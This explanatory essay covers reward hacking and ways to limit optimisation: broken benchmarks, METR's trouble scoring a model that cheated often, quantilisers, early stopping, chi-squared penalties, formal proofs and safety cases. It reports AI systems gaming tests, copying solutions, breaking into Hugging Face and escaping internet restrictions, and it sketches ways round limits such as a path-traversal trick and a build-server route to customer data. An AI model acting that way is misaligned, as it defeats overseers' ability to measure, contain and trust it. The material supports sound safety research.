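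Some of the broken tests are too weak and accept incomplete fixes. About 25 per cent of the benchmark is still broken if one excludes the tasks for which this was the engineers' main complaint. A system that failed all of those remaining broken tasks could score at most 75 per cent, but the best score was 80.3 per cent. Either some of the tasks were easier than the engineers thought, or the best system passed by guessing, remembering solutions or gaming the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions evidence of copying. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' version histories.

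Faulty tests may do more harm in training than in measurement. If a test rejects all correct work, the only attempts that earn a reward are those that guess or remember what it accepts, or that exploit it. This is an extreme case of the problem in Wu and Tang's experiments, where hacking returned because honest attempts earned too little reward.

### How cheating distorts measurement

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble measuring the *50 per cent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. This horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

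| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule for cheating can greatly affect a model's estimated horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. These tasks would therefore lie beyond the horizon, exactly at it or within it, respectively.

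None of the three rules shows whether a model that cheated could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as failure can therefore understate the model's ability. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding cheating attempts removes evidence about the tasks where cheating was most common, and for GPT-5.6 Sol this left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

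Whether cheating counts as success also affects comparisons between models. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR considered none of its estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, but warned that if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, it might only have learned to avoid detection.

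### Searching harder with a sound checker

Suppose a checker is sound and answers only yes or no, but the specification is too weak. On an easy problem, a model writes a correct program 1 per cent of the time and a wrong program that meets the specification 0.1 per cent of the time. Best-of-n sampling picks at random among the programs that pass, so about 9 per cent of the programs it returns are wrong, whatever the value of n. A larger n only makes it more likely that at least one program passes. With a learned checker that gives graded scores, the share of wrong programs can rise with n, because stronger selection can favour whatever the checker overrates most.

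On a hard problem, the model might write a correct program once in 100,000 attempts and a wrong program that the checker accepts once in 1,000. In that case, 99 per cent of the accepted programs are wrong. With a single attempt, the system almost always returns nothing, which does little harm. With 1,000 attempts, it returns a wrong program with a valid proof about 63 per cent of the time.

If the specification excluded that wrong program, 1,000 attempts at the hard problem would return nothing about 99 per cent of the time. A longer search would then be useful, because any program it returned would be correct, and 100,000 attempts would find one about 63 per cent of the time. An unsound checker could still let a wrong program through by accepting a false proof. A test that rejected all correct programs would reduce the rate of correct solutions to zero even on the easy problem, and any program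 it accepted would be wrong.

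## Limiting how hard a system optimises

On the hard programming problem, searching 1,000 candidates instead of one raised the chance of a wrong program from 0.1 per cent to 63 per cent. No fault in the specification could have raised it more than a thousandfold. Best-of-n returns a bad output only if at least one of its n draws is bad. If each draw is bad with probability p, this happens with probability

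1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The bound holds for every proxy, however wrong, because it doesn't depend on the scores. So a developer who can't fix a proxy can still limit the harm by limiting how far selection moves the system from its base policy.

### Quantilisers

A *q-quantiliser* ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as an alternative to agents that maximise a score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

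The outputs in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base policy π₀. Choosing only among them divides each one's probability by q, and every other output gets a probability of zero. The quantiliser π therefore satisfies π(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q for every output y. If c(y) is the harm that y causes, and harm is never negative, then

Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(y) c(y).

Expected harm is at most 1/q times what the base policy would cause, even if nobody can write down what counts as harm.

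No policy with this guarantee has a higher average proxy score than the quantiliser. A policy that made some output more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if that output were the only harmful one. The best policy within this cap gives the highest-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantiliser does.

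In the earlier world of a million states, the proxy's only error is to score one worthless state highest. If the base policy is equally likely to reach every state and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses at random among the 10,000 states the proxy scores highest. It gets an average true value of about 0.995 and lands in the worthless state on average once in 10,000 choices. A maximiser lands there every time, which is why Cross and colleagues favour designs like the quantiliser.

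Best-of-100 has the same cap as this quantiliser, a factor of 100, but its average output scores slightly lower on the proxy, at the 99.0th percentile of the base policy instead of the 99.5th. Ranking every possible output is usually impractical, but a developer can draw 10,000 outputs and pick one at random from the best 100. On average 10,000p of the draws are bad, and each has at most a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so the result is bad with probability at most 100p. Taking the single best of the 10,000 would raise this limit to 10,000p.

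### Many choices in a row

If the base policy causes a disaster in one choice out of a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most 10⁻⁴ per choice. Over 10,000 such choices, these limits add up to 1, so their sum no longer limits the chance of at least one disaster. If the choices are independent and each carries the maximum risk, that chance is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under the base policy.

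This calculation assumes that the base policy's risk stays at one in a million whatever the system did earlier. The risk is greater when a disaster takes several steps that are harmless on their own. Suppose a disaster requires five particular choices in a row, and the base policy makes each of them 1 per cent of the time. The base policy completes the sequence once in ten billion attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 at every step could complete it every time, because it can make each of the five choices up to 100 times as likely.

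Applying the quantiliser once, to whole plans, would limit the chance of that sequence to one in 100 million, but it would give up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of 10,000 independent, normally distributed scores, one for each choice. Quantilising each choice with q = 0.01 raises its average score by about 2.7 standard deviations. Quantilising the whole plan raises the total by about 2.7 standard deviations of the total, which works out to only 0.027 of a single choice's standard deviation per choice.

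### What the base policy has to supply

The cap on the quantiliser's risk is a multiple of the base policy's risk, so it gives no protection if the base policy is already dangerous. Once the base policy's risk reaches q, the cap reaches 1.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers base policies made up of human demonstrations. The true reward is the written reward plus an unwritten part that the demonstrators also act on. Suppose the unwritten part lowers the demonstrators' true reward by k on average. If the written reward never underrates an action, the unwritten part lowers a quantiliser's true reward by at most k/q on average. If the written reward can underrate actions by up to c, this limit rises by (1/q − 1)c, because unwritten gains on ordinary actions can offset large unwritten losses on the top-scoring ones in the demonstrators'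 average. With q = 0.1, k = 0.01 and c = 1, the limit rises from 0.1 to 9.1. If c has no limit, only exact copying of the demonstrators has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot should move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward, so an agent trained on the proxy leans until it falls over. The other tasks were driving a car up a hill and playing a pinball game in which players can trap the ball to score indefinitely. In all three tasks, the quantilisers did better than agents trained to maximise the proxy. However, only the robot quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation of the demonstrators, and in the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

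Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee, but the guarantee covers an exact quantiliser. Carey instead trained networks to copy the best demonstrations, and at q = 0.01 that means copying about four of the 380 recorded pinball games.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

Early stopping instead limits optimisation by using an estimate of how wrong the proxy could be. Karwowski and colleagues represent each reward as a direction in the space of policies. Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward.

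Suppose that a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's, so it is at most φ + θ from the step. If φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, the step raises every reward that could be the true one. The developer can measure φ, because the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved is proportional to cos φ. Training should therefore stop when

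proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible gain.

For θ = 30 degrees, this means stopping once a step gains less than half as much as the steepest possible step. For θ = 60 degrees, it means stopping once a step gains less than 87 per cent as much, which may happen the first time training meets a boundary and has to turn.

True reward can't fall before the stopping point. If each step points further from the proxy's direction than the last, as in steepest ascent, every later step would also fail the test. Stopping there then gives the best worst-case result of any point on that training run.

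Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule on the random problems from their earlier experiment. It prevented every fall in true reward, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most others would keep rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

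The researchers had generated both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. A designer has to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to judge some of the system's behaviour. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may do no better than unlimited training. In large environments, the designer also has to use trial runs to estimate the distance moved, which can take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

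With language models, the best point to stop optimising can come early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues with 25 per cent noise in the preference labels, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Best-of-n made answers worse once n exceeded 16. At n = 17, any kind of output can become at most 17 times as likely as before, which tightly limits the risk of rare disasters but doesn't prevent an ordinary decline in quality.

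Khalaf and colleagues allow finer adjustment with *best-of-Poisson* sampling, which draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. The developer can tune the average number of candidates, which need not be a whole number. This average is also the cap on harm.

### Preparing for the worst objective

A designer who is unsure of the true objective can list several candidates and choose the policy whose lowest score across the list is highest. If the true objective is on the list, the policy achieves at least that lowest score on it.

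In the toy boat race with γ = 0.9, racing returns 10 points and circling returns 27. Suppose the designer can't decide whether points or finishing matters, and scales each so that its best possible score is 1. Racing scores 0.37 for points and 1 for finishing, while circling scores 1 and 0, so racing has the better worst case. A boat that raced 61 per cent of the time and circled otherwise would do better, scoring 0.61 on both. But if finishing is all that matters, this mixture earns 39 per cent less of the true reward than racing would, and if the designer leaves finishing out, the boat will always circle.

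The set of candidate rewards can also be infinite, such as all rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. For this set, Karwowski and colleagues split a policy's action frequencies into a part along the proxy's direction and a part at right angles to it. The policy with the best worst case maximises the length of the first part minus tan θ times the length of the second. A designer who trusts the proxy less chooses a larger θ, which increases the penalty on behaviour that the proxy doesn't reward.

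### Chi-squared penalties

*Correlated Proxies* starts from something easier to test than an angle, the correlation r between proxy and true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Its method subtracts a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

In tasks with many steps, y is a state-action pair, and π(y) is how often the policy visits it. The formula averages the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the policy that produces an extreme output once in 100 attempts has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

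To see what the penalty guarantees, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². If the average proxy reward rises by g, the true reward must therefore rise by at least

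(g − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. The guarantee relies on a correlation measured under the base policy, but it holds for any new policy that only does things the base policy sometimes does.

A limit on chi-squared divergence from the base policy protects less well against rare disasters than quantilisation does. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and causes the disaster at most 0.01 per cent of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could cause it about 1 per cent of the time.

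*Correlated Proxies* reports experiments on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
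| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid-19 policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

The chi-squared penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 per cent in the Covid-19 task.

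Much of the improvement comes from comparing the states that policies reach as well as their actions. In the insulin task, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, which barely changes its actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that penalties on actions alone generally can't guarantee any improvement in true reward.

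A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states to reach, so the two kinds of comparison are the same for this task. The chi-squared penalty outperformed the KL penalty by less than the variation between runs, so the experiment is weak evidence for replacing KL in current chatbot training. Penalties on states may matter more for agents that act over many steps.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that these experiments chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a real developer can't do. They calculate the worst case exactly, over all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. In the same units, the smallest possible rise in true reward is

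rg − √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²)).

In the example above, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. The subtracted term is smaller because the part of the policy's change that raises the proxy can't also raise something uncorrelated with the proxy.

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise this quantity on the same five tasks. For the chatbot, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the true reward was one with 8 billion. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from the earlier method, and similar true rewards. The improvement in worst-case reward is less impressive because they trained for it. The reported rewards also exclude runs that reached states the base policy never visits, where the worst case has no lower limit.

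Such runs occurred because the earlier method undertrained the separate network that has to estimate the divergence. Policies could therefore enter unfamiliar states without incurring the full penalty. More training greatly reduced visits to such states. However, the estimated penalty is itself a proxy, and a strong optimiser may exploit its errors.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes best-of-n sampling more cautious by lowering an answer's proxy score more the more unusual the answer is. If the reduction is at least as large as the proxy's error on every answer, the adjusted score never exceeds the answer's true value. Proving this would require a bound on the error that holds for all answers, which developers seldom have.

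### Getting round the limit

Users can still select among the outputs of a system that limits its own optimisation. Suppose the base policy gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 gives it once in 10,000. A user who asks 1,000 times and keeps the most dangerous answer has about a 10 per cent chance of obtaining that one. Someone with the model's weights can also remove the limit or train the model further.

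An operator can also undo early stopping by choosing the best of 10,000 answers from the finished model. The model may also do the searching itself. Suppose the base policy responds to one task in 10,000 by writing and running a program that searches exhaustively for the highest proxy score. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could do this as often as once in 100 tasks, and the cap does not limit how hard the program searches. The bound on expected harm holds only if the developer's estimate of the base policy's harm includes the harm these programs cause. There is about a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 test runs of the base policy would include no such program.

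## Combining proofs, tests and limits in a safety case

A cap on optimisation can stop failures that are rare under the base policy from becoming common, but a developer still needs tests to estimate how often the base policy fails, and some assurance that the system can't get round the cap. A *safety case* combines these into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically relied on safety cases. In 2024 the AI developer Anthropic judged that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was "probably infeasible". It still wanted safety cases to be clear and checkable, and ideally to set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

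### The record of verified software

Engineers have used a few formally verified programs for long enough to check the proofs against experience. One is seL4, a *kernel*, the central part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code behave only as a formal specification allows, whatever calls other programs make to it. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools for it, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. Before the main work on the C proof began, student projects, automatic analysis and other use had exposed 16 defects in the code, and the proof exposed another 144.

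The team assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, about 600 lines of assembly language and the hardware worked correctly. A later proof removed the need to trust the compiler. The hardware assumption failed in 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack that reads a kernel's memory through side effects that occur when many Intel processors execute instructions early. The kernel's code still met its specification, but the processor model omitted these side effects. The developers had to add a workaround for the affected processors.

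CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, Leroy (2009) described a proof, which took about three person-years of work, that the translated program behaves as the C source prescribes if the source has a defined meaning. Two years later, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues tested many compilers on randomly generated programs and found wrong translations from all of them. In CompCert, they found six such bugs in the first stage of translation, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Leroy then extended the proof to more of the first stage, and about six years of processor time spent testing the newer version revealed no wrong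 translations.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to files and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers built a tool to test these parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

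Sixteen bugs in three research systems are too few to give a failure rate, but they were concentrated in assumptions and interfaces, which matches the experience with seL4 and CompCert. An ordinary user runs into such a fault only by accident. When an AI system gains by breaking a rule, a sound proof rules out violations within the part it covers, so any way of breaking the rule that training discovers must use a fault outside that part.

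### What engineers can prove around a model

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the field based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The agenda's examples concern the computers and software around a model. The table adds memory safety, which the seL4 proof already provides for a kernel.

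| Part | What a proof can establish | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | The agent can read and write only the listed files | Whether the list is right |
| Isolation | Two agents can communicate only through declared channels | Channels that the hardware model leaves out |
| Memory safety | The sandbox program never reads or writes outside its own memory | Other errors in the program |
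| Permission rules | No sequence of requests releases a change without approval | Whether the approver understood the change |
| Limits on outgoing data | At most a fixed amount leaves the network each day | Which data leave |

Like the proof for a shield, these proofs require no knowledge of the model's weights. Each assumes the model may send any request in any order, so the proof holds even if training gives the model a hostile goal.

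Suppose a permission checker lets an agent write a file only if the file's path begins with /shop/. A one-line proof can show that the checker enforces this rule for every path the agent could request. But many file systems read two dots as "go up one folder", so /shop/../keys passes the check but leads to /keys, and the agent can overwrite the company's keys. An engineer can fix this by making the checker work out the real location first, then proving that every location it allows is inside /shop/.

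Amazon combined proofs with tests to check its permission language, Cedar. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) explains that the developers proved properties of a mathematical model of Cedar, then ran random inputs through both the model and the real program to look for differences. The proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed another 21.

Whether a limit on outgoing data is enough depends on what the company wants to protect. At 10 kilobytes a day, an agent would need about 27,000 years to copy a 100-gigabyte database, but it could send out 300 secret keys of 32 bytes each on the first day.

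Much of what Gekker and colleagues describe is still a proposal. For instance, engineers would have to verify a compiler or a language's runtime system to enforce strict interfaces between programs that several agents work on. Gekker and colleagues are optimistic because AI coding agents may make such proofs take far less work than they did for seL4. The paper discloses that one of its co-authors co-founded a company whose products closely match these recommendations. The AI-built verifier Vibecheck gives the forecast some independent support.

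### A safety case for a code-editing agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain the software behind its online shop. The agent works on an isolated copy of the code. For each task it drafts four changes, and the system proposes the one that scores best on automatic tests. A person reviews the proposal, and a deployment program releases approved changes. The company claims that over a year's work of 10,000 tasks, the agent will expose no customer records and will cause, on average, at most one serious outage.

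| Part of the argument | Evidence | Main assumption | Effect of harder optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't read customer records | Proof about access rights and isolation | No records appear in the code or its test data | Proof unaffected; assumption under more strain |
| No change goes live without a person's approval | Proof about the deployment program | The agent can't edit that program or obtain an approver's key | Proof unaffected; assumption under more strain |
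| The agent seldom drafts a harmful change | Test: none in 3,000 drafts | Real tasks resemble the test tasks, and the agent behaves the same in both | Weakens badly |
| Selection raises the rate of harm at most fourfold | Proof of the best-of-n limit | The agent that drafts is the one the company tested | Fails after any further training, until the company repeats the tests |
| Reviewers catch most harmful changes | Test: they caught 95 of 100 planted faults | The agent's faults resemble the planted ones | Weakens badly |
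| Operators undo nine in ten bad changes before a serious outage | Rehearsals | Bad changes leave the backups intact | Weakens if the agent's changes can affect the backups |

The parts of the safety case about outages can be combined to estimate how many serious outages to expect each year. Finding no harmful change in 3,000 drafts gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful drafts is below about 0.1 per cent. Choosing among four drafts can raise this to 0.4 per cent at most, or 40 harmful proposals a year. If reviewers miss 5 per cent of those, two go live, and if operators undo nine in ten in time, the company can expect 0.2 serious outages a year. The proof about the deployment program justifies multiplying these figures because it rules out any route past the reviewers. The figures themselves are estimates. For example, five misses in 100 are consistent with a true miss rate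 of about 10 per cent, which would double the expected number of outages to 0.4 a year.

Suppose the company trains the agent further and rewards it whenever reviewers approve a change. Of the planted faults, 90 were obvious and the reviewers caught them all, while 10 were subtle and the reviewers caught half. Training discourages obvious faults, because reviewers reject them, but reinforces the subtle faults that get through. If all the remaining harmful changes are subtle, reviewers miss 50 per cent of them. Expected serious outages then rise from 0.2 to 2 a year, twice what the company claimed, even if the agent proposes harmful changes no more often than before. The reviewers would still score 95 if the company repeated the exercise with the same planted faults.

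The company could also repeat the test on 3,000 drafts, but the new result would mean little if the testers overlook the same subtle faults as the reviewers, or if the agent has learned to recognise tests. Tests can also miss failures when their tasks differ from real use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and concluded that a test is most useful when its tasks match real use in kind and length.

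The proofs are just as valid after the extra training, but a stronger agent is more likely to find what they leave out. Many companies have a build server, a computer that runs the tests whenever someone proposes a code change. If the agent can write test files, the build server will run the agent's code before a person approves it. If the server also holds a password for the customer database, the agent can read customer records through it. The proof about the agent's own access rights is still correct, but the first line of the safety case is false. The company would have to extend the proof to every program that runs code the agent wrote, or keep the password off the build server.

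A second reviewer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 5 per cent of faults and their errors are independent, both miss 0.25 per cent of faults. If they have identical blind spots, both still miss 5 per cent. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and advise against relying mainly on one agent to review another.

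### What developers now require as evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. By September 2026, OpenAI had a strong reason to do so. Its agents had broken into the AI model host Hugging Face in July, and it had paused training of its most capable models after another agent got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

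The guidelines ask for several kinds of evidence. Staff should review training data by hand and with AI agents, repair tasks that reward cheating, and adjust graders to penalise it. They should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that would block a run. They should also have versions of the model attack its sandbox, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

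This evidence comes from tests, reviews and records, so most of it weakens under optimisation, as parts of the code-editing case do. A model's failure to escape its sandbox is evidence only that this version did not find a way out. Some containment claims would suit formal proof. Engineers could try to prove that no permitted path leads from the training cluster to the internet, though the proof would not cover any path missing from their model of the network.

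OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to internal use, and again before releasing it to the public. During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. Once the model has wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. The Hugging Face incident persuaded the company not to rely on sandboxes alone.

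OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
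- Observers could detect the reasoning behind it.

Two of these four claims depend on the last. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean test result and a clean record of internal use are both much weaker evidence. A safety case that multiplied four small probabilities of error, as if the claims were independent, would greatly overstate how much confidence is justified.

### Cases written to persuade

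A safety case is a proxy for the safety of the system, and the people who write it need approval and can revise the argument until they get it. Suppose a system is unsafe, and each reasonable way of analysing the evidence has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly making it look safe. A team that tries 20 independent analyses and reports the most favourable has a 64 per cent chance of producing a convincing case. This is best-of-n sampling applied to arguments, and it can happen without any dishonesty. An AI system that drafts safety cases could try thousands of versions.

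In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents called "risk cases". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

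OpenAI's guidelines adopt a version of Leveson's remedy. 卜 (Bu Shuqing) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a different member of staff must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the evidence, and the company must have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new finding undermines the case.

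A dissenting report makes it harder to argue selectively, because the critic can look for analyses the authors left out. It would work better if the team also had to set its tests and thresholds before seeing any results. However, the critic and the people with vetoes all work for the company that wants to train the model. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, has left the company and warned of a "broken" culture of moving from launch to launch without enough care, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Mowshowitz thinks, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that OpenAI's proposals would greatly improve on current practice if fully carried out, but might still not be enough.

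Outside assessors have less reason to favour a launch, but they depend on the developer for evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to researchers, depending on what the assessment needs. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

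The Nimrod safety case failed despite independent review, and Haddon-Cave criticised the adviser for supporting it without proper checks. An outside reviewer therefore needs access, time to examine the evidence and the power to stop the project. OpenAI has since proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open who would enforce this. The thresholds would depend partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't yet verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.
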